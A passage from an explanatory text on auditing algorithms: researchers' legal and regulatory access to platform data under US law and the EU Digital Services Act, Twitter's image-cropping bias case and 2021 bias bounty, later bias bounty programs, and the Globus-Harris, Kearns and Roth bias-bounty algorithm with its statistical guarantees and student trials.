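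AlgorithmWatch replied that it kept data only from accounts it was studying and deleted everything else on arrival. It took Facebook's words as a threat to sue, though Facebook denied making one. AlgorithmWatch ended the project in July because it could not afford a court case against a company that size. No court ruled on the privacy complaint. Deleting bystanders' posts on the volunteer's computer would have protected them better than deleting the posts on the server, but it would not have resolved the complaint about the terms of service.

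### Scraping under American law

In the United States, researchers also once had to worry about prison. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Prosecutors could argue that breaking a website's terms of service exceeds authorized access. Many sites forbid fake accounts and automated copying, so under this reading auditors who use sockpuppets would be committing a crime.

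Christian Sandvig and other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because they wanted to test hiring sites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal district court in Washington decided in March 2020 that breaking a site's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the act. The judge reasoned that otherwise every site's owner could decide what counts as a crime. Since the planned research would not violate the act, the court dismissed the case without ruling on the researchers' free-speech claim.

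A district court's decision doesn't bind other courts. The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), deciding that a person who is allowed to access certain information does not violate the act by doing so for an improper purpose. But it left open whether terms of service can set the limits of access. In 2022, a federal appeals court found that hiQ, a firm that copied public pages from LinkedIn, probably did not violate the act. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken its contract with LinkedIn.

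American auditors therefore face little risk of prosecution for breaking terms of service, but a company can still sue them for breach of contract, block their software or ban them, as Facebook banned the New York team. A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith testers. It would remove these remaining risks, and researchers have asked AI developers for one too.

### Europe's right to platform data

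Platforms used to supply some data voluntarily. Twitter, now X, gave academics free access through an API, which lets one program request data from another. Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran CrowdTangle, a tool for following popular posts. X withdrew its free academic access in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle a year later, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*.

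The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires large platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. Article 40 applies to services that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. Under Article 40(12), researchers studying what the act calls systemic risks, such as illegal content or damage to elections, can obtain data that is already public. ANCOM's *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, guidance from Romania's regulator, confirms that researchers at non-profit organizations can apply as well as academics. Under Article 40(4), researchers can request non-public data, but a national regulator must vet them first. The European Commission (2025) requires these applicants to belong to a research institution and to publish their results free of charge.

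Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Its first fine under the act, in December 2025, was €120 million against X. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that €40 million of this was for obstructing researchers. X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled their applications badly, limited how much data they could request, and forbidden them to collect data independently.

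*X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes X's first proposed remedies as inadequate, but the European Commission accepted a revised plan in mid-July 2026. X promised free access, faster screening of applications, and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). It has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. A board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit measures, and the Commission added clarifications before accepting it. X is contesting the fine in court, and the American government has announced that it will join X's side (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

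Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has promised only to stop forbidding scraping in its contract, and could still block researchers' software by technical means. They also question X's appeal to confidentiality, since the company sold equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

Meta's case has moved more slowly. In October 2025, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta on access for researchers and on its tools for reporting illegal content. Meta settled the part about reporting and appeals on November 30, 2026, with binding commitments, described in the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* that the findings on researchers' access remain unresolved.

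Even researchers who get access may receive incomplete data on what users see. During the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, Bekavac and Palmieri used sockpuppets to record everything Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed sent to a user's device. They then requested the same posts through the companies' official research tools. Instagram's tool excluded 49% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of the posts became unavailable within weeks, and the share was about twice as high for political posts. TikTok's tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends about a post. On both platforms, the missing information was largely the companies' own labels, such as those marking posts they had moderated or ranked lower.

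An auditor using only the official tools would mostly see how people behave on a platform and learn little about how it treats their posts. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure the gap only because they collected their own data, and the New York researchers needed Ad Observer for the same reason.

The route to non-public data opened in October 2025. One team, including two members who had taken part in a pilot of the process, applied for TikTok data on the first day. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator, which handles TikTok, turned the team down in February 2026 on five of seven points. Among other things, the team had not proved that it was sufficiently independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure. By May, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research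 requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had still not approved any, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

Weller advised researchers to keep using scraping and data donations alongside legal requests. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the services it supervises under the same law, classing it as a search engine because the law has no category for chatbots.

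## Bias bounties, from Twitter's contest onwards

Researchers usually have to fight platforms for data, but a company can also invite outsiders to look for faults and pay them for what they find. Companies have long used bug bounties to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. A bias bounty pays them for reporting unfair or harmful behavior by a model. Two articles proposed the idea in 2018, according to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), and Twitter held the first bias bounty in the summer of 2021. Entrants looked for faults in the site's picture-cropping software, which Twitter's users had already tested without pay.

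### The users' experiments

On September 18, 2020, PhD student Colin Madland posted on Twitter that Zoom's virtual backgrounds failed to recognize a Black colleague's face. He included a picture of the two of them side by side. Twitter cropped large pictures to fit a preview, and on phones the preview showed only Madland, who is white. He swapped the two sides and posted the picture again, but the preview still showed him (Masters of Media, *Who gets previewed?*, 2020).

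Other users began experimenting over the weekend. One combined portraits of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, and the preview consistently left Obama out. When another test used two photographs of Michael Jackson, the preview showed the one with lighter skin, even after a bot had distorted the faces almost beyond recognition. Dantley Davis, a Twitter executive, at first wondered whether facial hair explained Madland's result.

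The Obama picture was weak evidence about race. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* notes that Google's cropping tool would have chosen Obama from the same picture, while Apple's would have centered on McConnell's red tie. One user tested Twitter's software on 92 pairs of faces from a standard research collection, all with plain white backgrounds. In this test, the software chose Black faces more often than white ones.

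Twitter published its answer on October 1 in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). Before launching the software, the company had joined two faces from different groups in one picture, in random order, and recorded which one the software chose. It ran 200 trials for each of four pairings: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. The company reported no sign of racial or gender bias.

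That test was too small to rule out a modest preference. In 200 trials, one group would have to be chosen about 115 times for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the software chose white faces 54% of the time, the figure Twitter later measured, a test of this size would detect the preference less than a fifth of the time.

In the same post, Twitter still reported that it had found no bias, but it promised to rely less on automatic cropping and to show people how a picture would look before they posted it.

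### How the software chose a crop

Twitter had cropped image previews since 2018 with a saliency model, which predicts how much people will tend to look at each part of a picture. Twitter trained the model on researchers' recordings of where people's eyes went when they viewed photographs.

The software laid a grid over a picture, and the model scored every point on the grid. Faces, text, objects and areas of high contrast tended to score high. The software then found the highest-scoring point and trimmed either the width or the height, keeping that point inside the preview. If the left and right halves had almost the same pattern of scores, it kept the middle.

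Suppose a tall picture contains two faces whose best points score 0.81 and 0.80. The preview has room for only one, so the software picks the higher score and crops out the second person. If it instead drew one of the two points at random, in proportion to their scores, each person would appear about half the time. Always taking the highest score also gives everyone who posts the picture the same crop, so if the picture becomes popular, millions of people may see the same person left out.

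Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, call this effect argmax bias, after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value. They considered several ways to avoid it. Choosing the focal point by a random draw would make previews unpredictable, and averaging the best points could center the crop on the empty space between two people. Users could choose the focal point themselves, but this would take some effort with every picture. Twitter could also stop cropping and show the whole picture, which needs no model.

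### What Twitter's own study found

Yee and her two co-authors worked at Twitter, and their paper reports the further analysis the company had promised in October. They collected photographs of celebrities and sorted them into four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which contained the highest-scoring point, repeating this 10,000 times.

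The table combines results from the paper with those in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). Without any preference, every figure would be 50%.

| Comparison | Group chosen more often | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
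| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The users were right about the direction of the racial disparity, though it was smaller than the viral pictures suggested. A 54 to 46 split would not raise a warning under the four-fifths rule used in American hiring, since 46 is 85% of 54. The split between white women and Black men, at 57%, clearly would. An audit that looked at race and sex separately would have missed this gap, which was the largest.

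The paper's margin of error of one percentage point applies only to the photographs in the collection. The smallest group had 213 photographs, so each appeared about 47 times in a single comparison. Another set of photographs could give somewhat different figures.

The background also mattered. When the researchers scored each photograph alone, then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. This may also explain why the user who tested faces on white backgrounds got the opposite result. Yee and colleagues call the explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the disparity, which leaves people out of previews whether the cause is skin color or contrast.

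Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures to women's chests or legs. The researchers checked 100 photographs of each sex and found at most three per group in which the crop missed the head, typically because it centred on something like the number on a sports jersey. They found no general pattern, but still argued that a viewer who sees a woman's body without her head doesn't know that the crop was centred on a number.

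For this reason, they recommended giving the decision back to the person posting rather than adjusting the model until every group came out at 50%. A model can't tell whether two people in a photograph are colleagues or a suspect and a victim, and choosing whom to show means something different in each case.

Twitter began testing uncropped photographs with a small group of users in March 2021 and introduced them for everyone on its phone apps in May, the month it published the study. The apps then cropped only unusually shaped photographs. The website kept using the old cropping software for some time.

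The bounty therefore didn't cause the main design change, which came before it. Public anger probably did more than measurement to start the change, since Twitter had promised it before its researchers confirmed any bias. The study may have affected how far the change went. In October the company had talked about more choices and better previews, and by May it had concluded that how to crop a picture "is a decision best made by people".

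### The contest

Rumman Chowdhury joined Twitter after the users' experiments to lead META, its team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability. She had thought of a bias bounty three years earlier at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*, her team had about four weeks to organize one for the 2021 conference. Support from Twitter's chief technology officer helped overcome internal objections, and the cropping code was already public, which eased worries about trade secrets.

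Anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties, could enter the contest from July 30 to August 6, 2021. Twitter (2021) supplied the saliency model and the cropping code. Entrants had to describe a harm, explain why it mattered, provide code that reproduced it, and suggest a score for their own entry.

The judges first gave each entry points for the type of harm. Stereotyping, denigration and underrepresentation earned more than economic, psychological or reputational harm. A harm that arose from ordinary pictures earned more than one that required a doctored picture. The judges then multiplied the points by factors for severity, the number of users affected, the quality of the argument and evidence, and creativity, so a low mark on any factor reduced the whole score. An entry could score higher by showing harm across several identities, such as race and age together.

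Twitter's contest had received eight entries by the last evening and about four times as many by the next morning. The team had less than 48 hours to read them before the winners were chosen by four judges, including Twitter's head of security. The prizes totaled $7,000.

| Prize | Winner | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First, $3,500 | Bogdan Kulynych, graduate student | Younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine faces score higher |
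| Second, $1,000 | HALT AI, a company | The software rarely chooses people with white hair and sometimes crops out wheelchair users |
| Third, $500 | Roya Pakzad, human rights researcher | In memes, the software prefers English text to Arabic |
| Most innovative, $1,000 | Vincenzo di Cicco, engineer | Emoji with lighter skin score higher |
| Most generalizable, $1,000 | Anonymous | Adding a plain border to a picture prevents the crop |

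Kulynych used a computer-vision model to generate realistic portraits of people who do not exist. He ran each portrait through Twitter's saliency model and noted its highest score. He then altered the face to raise this score, while keeping its other features much the same, and compared the altered faces with the originals. According to HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*, lighter skin raised the score in 37% of cases, a more stereotypically feminine face in a quarter, and a younger appearance in 18%.

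Kulynych compared each face with another version of itself, which avoids a weakness of Twitter's study, where photographs of different celebrities also differed in lighting, clothing and background. But several features often changed together, such as the color and smoothness of the skin, and a person had to judge whether a face had become more feminine. A higher score for a single portrait also doesn't show how often real people are cropped out of group photographs.

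Kulynych said that a week left too little time for rigor. In remarks quoted in The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021), he thought the speed was worth it, because a company could learn of a possible harm early instead of leaving the software in use for years while researchers gathered proof. A bounty entry is therefore closer to a well-documented lead than to a finished audit. He also warned that many harms are not mistakes. A feed that spreads clickbait to keep people reading may be working as the company intended, and a search for bugs will not change it.

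After the contest, Twitter said it would use the scoring system in its own risk assessments and was already working to end saliency cropping. Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent program, but Twitter laid off most of her team in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Kucenko and colleagues found no later public bias bounty there.

### Choices in designing a bounty

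The Algorithmic Justice League, an American advocacy group, studied what lessons from computer security could apply to bias bounties. *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, the group's report by Kenway, François and colleagues, sets out the main choices an organizer has to make.

An organizer can accept reports about any organization, or only about those that have consented. Consent makes it easier to get access and a response, but requiring it excludes companies that would rather not know about their systems' faults. Testers can work for recognition alone, for a bounty, for a contract fee that does not depend on what they find, or for a salary. Under a bounty, the second person to report a fault usually gets nothing.

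Under the disclosure rules, testers may be free to publish after a fixed period, may need the company's agreement, or may never be allowed to publish. The organizer also chooses between closed-box and open-box access, and between a short contest and a permanent program. A contest attracts attention, but it can't catch faults that the company introduces after it ends.

Many organizers hire a firm such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to handle the reports. These firms have experience in checking claims and settling disputes, but the companies under test pay them. Kenway and colleagues found that this tends to bias the firms' decisions in favor of those companies, including on whether a report becomes public.

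Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found five programs, all run by American organizations.

| Organizer | What participants worked on | Access | Duration | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Its own image cropping | Model and code | 1 week | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | A new model for labeling faces | Dataset made for the contest | 1½ months | $16,000 |
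| US Department of Defense, 2024 | An open-source language model | Chat interface | 1½ months | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd, 2024 | Customers' language models | Customer decides | Customer decides | Depends on severity |
| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Data problems in three contests | Datasets | 1½ to 2 months each | $9,900 to $10,000 each |

Bias Buccaneers was a non-profit founded by Chowdhury, her Twitter colleague Jutta Williams and others. It gave participants 15,000 computer-generated faces and asked them to build a model that labeled skin tone, perceived gender and age. Entries scored well if they were accurate and their accuracy differed little between groups. The contest rewarded people for building a fairer model but did not audit anyone's product. Kucenko and colleagues found no published results, and the organization's website was offline when they looked.

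The Department of Defense came closer to Twitter's format. Anyone in the United States could question a language model through a chat window and look for discrimination relevant to the department's work, with no coding required. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the $9,000 first prize. He showed that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!" The department announced a second bounty, but Kucenko and colleagues found nothing more about it.

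Bugcrowd sells bias bounties as a private service. Its customers decide how long the test lasts, what it covers and how to rate severity, and only testers whom Bugcrowd trusts can take part. The public terms do not make clear whether those testers may ever publish. Such a program may well lead to repairs, but outsiders cannot tell, and a customer who ignores a report risks little embarrassment.

Humane Intelligence, a non-profit led by Chowdhury, planned ten contests. The first included a beginners' level, where people found gaps in a dataset of harmful chatbot replies and wrote prompts to fill them. The second asked for software that recognizes extremist propaganda in pictures. The third, with the Indian Forest Service, was about software for choosing where to plant trees, and people could enter by writing an essay on fairness. Humane Intelligence required less technical skill than most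 organizers, but by then the term "bias bounty" was also being used for ordinary data-science competitions.

An analyst at Forrester, a market research firm, told Communications of the ACM that about half a dozen companies, mainly in finance, would launch bias bounties in 2022. By November 2024, Twitter was still the only company known to have run one on its own AI tool, although some of Bugcrowd's customers may have done so privately.

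### Who gains from a bounty

Twitter got a lot of work for the $7,000 it paid out. In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, published by AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril compares the sum to two weeks' wages for a software engineer. A member of Twitter's ethics team said at the awards ceremony that the company would have needed a year to find the same biases. The average payment was roughly $220 per entry, based on about 32 entries, and most entrants received nothing. Kayser-Bril puts the average reward for finding a security flaw at more than $10,000.

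Chowdhury's defense was that people had been doing this work for years without pay, and that companies had benefited. This is true, but as Kenway and colleagues pointed out, the contest did not pay the users who had exposed the cropping problem in 2020. Larger prizes would help, though they also attract hasty and false reports that someone has to check. The Department of Defense spread its money more widely by paying $250 to everyone who passed a qualifying round. After the three main prizes, its budget had enough left for 32 such payments. Even so, Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything*, describe bug bounties in general as piecework for an insecure global workforce. Somebody who spends a week on a losing entry goes unpaid, a risk that a contract fee would remove.

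Kayser-Bril also objects that the cropping software was relatively unimportant, especially compared with the systems that rank Twitter's timeline or target its advertisements. Anyone could already test it by posting pictures from a dummy account. Kenway and colleagues add that Twitter risked little, because it had published the code, admitted the bias and partly retired the software.

The model was still worth studying because other companies use saliency models, and Twitter had trained its own on public eye-tracking data that others may also have used. Kulynych's method needed the model's scores, which a user posting pictures would never see. A first attempt probably needed a safe target too, given how much the published code helped the team win approval. The cropping contest may have been meant to lead to bounties on more important systems, but none of the later public programs opened a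 major platform's ranking or advertising system to outside testing.

The scoring drew criticism for giving more points to harms that affect more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League told Tech Brew that this discourages work on small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harms. The effect seems to have been limited, since entries about wheelchair users and Arabic script both won prizes. The scoring also rewarded severity, and the team created honorable mentions for important findings that scored too low to win. However, Twitter did not publish the winning scores, so outsiders can't calculate how much group size counted. They also can't tell from the list of winners which entries people never wrote because they expected to lose.

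A simple alternative would be to score severity per affected person, regardless of the group's size. Companies have a reason to resist this, because they must decide what to fix first and usually want to help as many users as possible. A separate prize for harms to small groups would avoid the conflict.

Technical demands also exclude people. Kucenko and colleagues found that most winners across the public programs had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI, even where the rules required no coding. In a study by Lam and colleagues, non-technical participants audited a comment classifier and found faults that experts largely overlooked, so a contest that mainly rewards data scientists probably misses some of what a crowd could contribute.

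### Who controls a bounty

Lopez, in a book chapter on the cropping case, argues that the contest strengthened Twitter's position. Users had spoken of bias to resist the company's power. Twitter then used the same language for its own benefit by measuring the bias itself and inviting the public to find more, which Lopez calls "counter-resistance". She also disputes how open the contest was. Entrants could submit pictures and see scores, heat maps and crops, but they got no real insight into how the model produced them.

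Kucenko and colleagues nevertheless class the access as open-box, because Twitter supplied the model and code. The disagreement is partly about what openness should achieve. Entrants could run and modify everything on their own computers, which is far more than most auditors can do. But they could not learn from a neural network's files alone why it selects one face over another, and they could not see the discussions in which Twitter had decided to use the model.

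Twitter had less control over the findings than Lopez's argument might suggest. Entrants could publish after a set period without asking permission, and press coverage was harsh. NBC ran a headline calling the algorithm racist, ageist, ableist and Islamophobic. Twitter's control lay mainly in choosing which system to open and when, so entrants could not, for example, submit a report on the timeline.

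*Bound by the Bounty* (2023) reports on a workshop about bias bounties with queer participants, who raised problems that better prizes would not solve. Documenting a harm may force people to reveal their sexuality or gender identity, or to read abuse aimed at them. A company running its own bounty has a conflict of interest and little reason to act on the reports. A bounty also assumes that the system will exist, while some participants might want to argue that nobody should build it. The paper concludes that bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them.

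Community ownership would address the conflict of interest but make access harder. The two non-profits in the survey were independent of the companies whose products affect the public, and both worked mainly with datasets. Without a company's consent, a community group could still run a closed-box bounty on a public product and publish the results on its own terms. It would need prize money and protection from lawsuits, and, like any other outside auditor, would have to press the company to fix any problems. Kucenko and colleagues suggest that companies and users design bounties together, though they expect some companies to see this as an extra burden.

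Companies have held back from bias bounties mainly because they bring trouble without much reward. Forrester's analyst said that a bounty exposes a company's "dirty laundry" to customers and regulators. A serious finding might require a new dataset or the withdrawal of a product. Customers and data-breach laws give companies a reason to pay for reports of security flaws anyway. Kayser-Bril sees no such incentive to pay for reports of bias, partly because the agencies meant to enforce discrimination law lack the money and skill to examine algorithms. He proposes stronger regulation, which would make an unreported bias cost a company more than a reported one.

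Even a company that welcomes reports needs staff who can assess them and have the authority to change the product. Kenway and colleagues warn that a bounty is of little use without such staff. Twitter's contest asked entrants to prove a harm but not to repair it, whereas Globus-Harris and colleagues propose paying people who submit a better model along with the fault.

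## A bounty algorithm that repairs the model

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a bounty in which entrants submit a fix with each problem they report. An entrant submits a rule, g, that picks out a group of people, such as women over 60, and a model, h, that makes fewer errors on that group than the company's current model, f. A computer tests the pair on data the entrant hasn't seen. If h does better than f by a large enough margin, the computer starts using h for that group and the entrant earns a reward. Unlike Twitter's bounty, this one doesn't need a panel to judge written arguments.

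Requiring a better model asks a lot of entrants, but a high error rate alone doesn't prove that the model can be improved. Any image classifier will do badly on blurry photographs, so an entrant who reported this would have found a weakness that nobody can remove. An entrant who sent in a hundred mistakes might have cherry-picked them, but the company can apply a rule like g to fresh data and see whether the mistakes recur.

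### What a fix is worth

Let μ be the group's share of the population. Let Δ be the gain in accuracy, meaning f's error rate on the group minus h's. Overall error is a weighted average:

μ × (error inside the group) + (1 − μ) × (error outside it)

Switching to h for the group lowers the first term by μ × Δ and leaves the second unchanged, so overall error falls by exactly μ × Δ.

Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, and f gets 30% of the group's cases wrong but only 10% of everyone else's. Overall error is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10, or 14%. If h cuts the group's error to 15%, overall error falls to 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10, or 11%. This 3-point drop equals the group's 15-point drop multiplied by its 20% share of the population.

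The company sets a minimum, ε, for this product. If every accepted fix must lower overall error by at least one percentage point, a model that starts at 14% error can take at most 14 fixes, because error can't fall below zero. A company that pays $1,000 for each point therefore owes at most $14,000, however many people enter.

However, the minimum excludes small groups. The product can never exceed the group's share of the population, so if the minimum is one percentage point, a group smaller than 1% can't qualify even if h removes every error. Twitter's scoring also favored large groups, but its team could make exceptions.

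The algorithm also doesn't try to close disparities. It accepts fixes for any group, including the one the model already serves best, so a gap between groups can grow. Globus-Harris and colleagues aim instead for the lowest achievable error for each group. They argue that every group would then do at least as well as under any model with equal error rates, which may equalize them by serving some people worse than necessary.

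### When a new fix harms an earlier group

The repaired model is a list of rules with the newest at the top. To make a prediction about someone, the software goes down the list to the first group that includes the person and uses that group's h. People in none of the groups get the original f. Overlapping groups cause trouble because a new rule overrides older ones for the people they share.

Suppose the first fix is for people over 60, a quarter of the population, and cuts their error to 10%. The second is for women, half the population, and cuts their error from 20% to 12%. The second fix helps younger women a great deal, but raises error among women over 60 from 10% to 18%. If half of the over-60s are women, error among everyone over 60 rises from 10% to 14%.

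To catch this, the algorithm keeps every earlier version of the model. After each accepted fix, it tests whether an earlier version did better on any group targeted by an accepted fix. In the example, the version before the second fix was four points better for the over-60s. They are a quarter of the population, so returning them to that version would lower overall error by one point, which meets the minimum. The algorithm therefore adds a rule at the top that sends everyone over 60 to the earlier version. Their error returns to 10%, and women's error falls further, from 12% to 10%.

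The new rule points to an earlier place in the list instead of copying that part of the list, so the model stays small. A repair can harm another group, so the algorithm checks again after each repair. The checking must end because each repair also lowers overall error and counts towards the maximum number of fixes.

Small groups get little from this protection. A named group's error is guaranteed to stay within ε/μ of its lowest earlier level, where μ is the group's share of the population. If ε is one percentage point, the error can be up to four points above that level for a group that makes up a quarter of the population, and up to 50 points above it for a group that makes up 2%.

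If nobody has named a group, the algorithm does not protect it from rising error. In a simulation with Oregon census data, the researchers introduced fixes for young and middle-aged people before any fix for a category that included Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Error in that category rose significantly in the meantime.

The order of the fixes also matters. Globus-Harris and colleagues proposed fixes for the same 11 groups in two different orders, using a model that predicted employment in New York. The final overall error was almost identical, but error for Black people differed by 6.5 percentage points between the two versions. The researchers call the results quite similar, which is true of overall error but not of error for this group.

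### Testing thousands of fixes on the same data

The company tests submissions on a hold-out set, a collection of records with known answers that it keeps from the entrants. Repeated testing can make this set misleading, because entrants can overfit to it. Suppose an entrant submits 1,000 fixes that are no better than the current model. Some will look better on the hold-out records by luck. If the entrant sees the scores, they can combine the lucky ones into a fix that does very well on those records but is useless for anyone else.

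To prevent it, Globus-Harris and colleagues limit what entrants can learn from the algorithm's answers. Entrants hear only whether the algorithm accepted a fix, and it accepts at most 2/ε fixes. If ε is one percentage point, at most 200 of 10,000 yes-or-no answers can be yes, which reduces the number of possible answer sequences from about 10^3,010 to at most 10^800.

For any one fixed submission, the hold-out estimate is very likely to be close to the truth. The proof adds up the small chances of a bad estimate over every submission that any sequence of answers could prompt. The data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible sequences, so having fewer of them greatly reduces the amount needed.

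The guarantee assumes that the loss for each prediction lies between 0 and 1, and that the n hold-out records are independent random draws from the population on which the company wants the model to work. Entrants may make up to U submissions and may use all the earlier answers in choosing them. The hold-out set must satisfy

n ≥ 65 ln(2U/δ) / ε³

where δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. (The printed theorem has δ′ here, but the proof gives δ.) The algorithm accepts a fix if μ × Δ is at least ¾ε on the hold-out set. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

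- every rejected fix would have lowered overall error by less than ε;
- every accepted fix lowers overall error by at least ε/2, and the new model does exactly as well as h on the group;
- the algorithm deals with all U submissions before it stops.

If the algorithm makes repairs for overlapping groups, U + 8/ε³ replaces U in the condition on n. The model can change at most 2/ε times, including repairs. When the process ends, either no fix worth ε exists for any group, or one exists but no entrant has found it. The second outcome may leave a poor model in place if few people take part.

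The amount of data needed depends far more on the minimum gain, ε, than on the number of submissions. For 10,000 submissions, a 5% chance of failure and an ε of one point, the formula requires about 840 million records, even without repairs. A million submissions would require about 36% more. Raising ε to ten points would cut the requirement to 840,000 records, but would exclude every group smaller than a tenth of the population. These are worst-case figures, and Globus-Harris and colleagues note that adding random noise to the checks would reduce them, by a factor of roughly ten when ε is one point.

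Christopher Tosh and Daniel Hsu independently devised an equivalent algorithm in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021), along with a more complicated one that needs less data. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives a practical search method that needs data on the order of 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. That is the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and could reduce the data needed about a hundredfold when ε is 0.01. But in this method a computer searches a fixed family of groups and models, so the reduction doesn't automatically extend to a bounty where people can submit anything.

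### Two trials with students

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the framework in the spring of 2022 in an undergraduate class at the University of Pennsylvania, where 83 students in 36 teams looked for fixes to models trained on American census data. Each team worked on its own copy, so the trial did not test how fixes from different teams combine. It also left out the protection against overfitting, and students saw the hold-out error after every attempt.

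One of the most successful teams made 15 accepted fixes, which cut overall error from 28.0% to 16.7%. The table shows five of them.

| Fix | Group | Share of population | Group error before | Group error after | Overall error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men | 52.4% | 28.7% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| 2 | Women | 47.6% | 27.2% | 16.6% | 17.0% |
| 3 | Non-white people aged 17 to 24 | 5.3% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 17.0% |
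| 8 | Real estate brokers and sales agents | 0.8% | 31.5% | 29.1% | 16.8% |
| 15 | People selected by a classifier trained on the model's errors | 0.1% | 56.0% | 32.0% | 16.7% |

Men and women together make up the whole dataset, so the first two fixes replaced the starting model for everybody. They produced 11.0 of the 11.3 points of improvement, which is better evidence of a weak starting model than of bias against either sex. The last fix cut its group's error rate sharply, but the percentages fit a group of just 25 people in the hold-out set, with errors falling from 14 to 8. Without the overfitting guard, a drop of six errors could easily be luck.

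The best teams combined their own exploration of the data with automated searches, and did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone. Okoroafor's paper suggests one reason automated searches may fall short. It proves that, unless P = NP, finding the best pair of group and model can be intractable even when finding the best group or the best model separately is easy. People can't solve this problem in general either, but they may know which groups to check.

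*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger competition from the spring of 2023. In it, 139 students in 45 teams had just over a month to improve predictions of income in the southern United States. All the teams tried to repair one shared model, and the software also applied each team's submissions to that team's private model. The dataset had 485,906 records, 15% of which were used to check the fixes.

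The teams made 6,914 submissions, but only 20 updates to the shared model were accepted, from 11 teams. One team made the first seven updates. Another automated its search and sent in 3,137 pairs, which created a queue that delayed everyone else. The organizers recommend a daily limit, which would also reduce overfitting. They also found the minimum gain hard to set. When they replayed the competition, a higher minimum gave a less accurate model and a lower one led to overfitting.

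On fresh test data, the shared model had an error score of 17,010.49, about 0.01% lower than the 17,012.32 of the best team's private model. *Diversified Ensembling* credits this narrow win to the pooling of contributions, but the shared model's head start could explain a margin that small. It began as a fairly accurate model built by the course staff, while the private models began with little more than the average income. The top models were similarly accurate but gave many individuals substantially different predictions, so a person's result can depend on which model the company uses.

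Human judgment helped the students again, with 25.8% of manually chosen fixes accepted compared with 13.6% of automated ones. But it also misled them when they defined groups by sex. They chose women 96% of the time, reasoning that discrimination lowers women's pay. A model trained on data that reflects a pay gap will probably learn the gap, though, and may predict women's low pay quite accurately. Other errors were probably accidental. People without a hearing disability made up about 98% of the dataset, yet all 95 submissions that used hearing disability selected them, perhaps because the census codes the answer in an unusual way.

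### What the algorithm can't repair

The algorithm compares predictions only with labels, the outcomes recorded in the data, so an accurate prediction of an unfair outcome counts as a success. If managers have underrated women for years and the label is the manager's rating, someone can win the bounty with a model that copies the managers more closely. Kucenko and colleagues mention a system that the city of Rotterdam used to predict welfare fraud. Its training data was biased, and it led to investigations of young single mothers with limited Dutch. A hold-out set drawn from the same records would have had the same bias, so a proposed fix could have passed the test and made the system worse.

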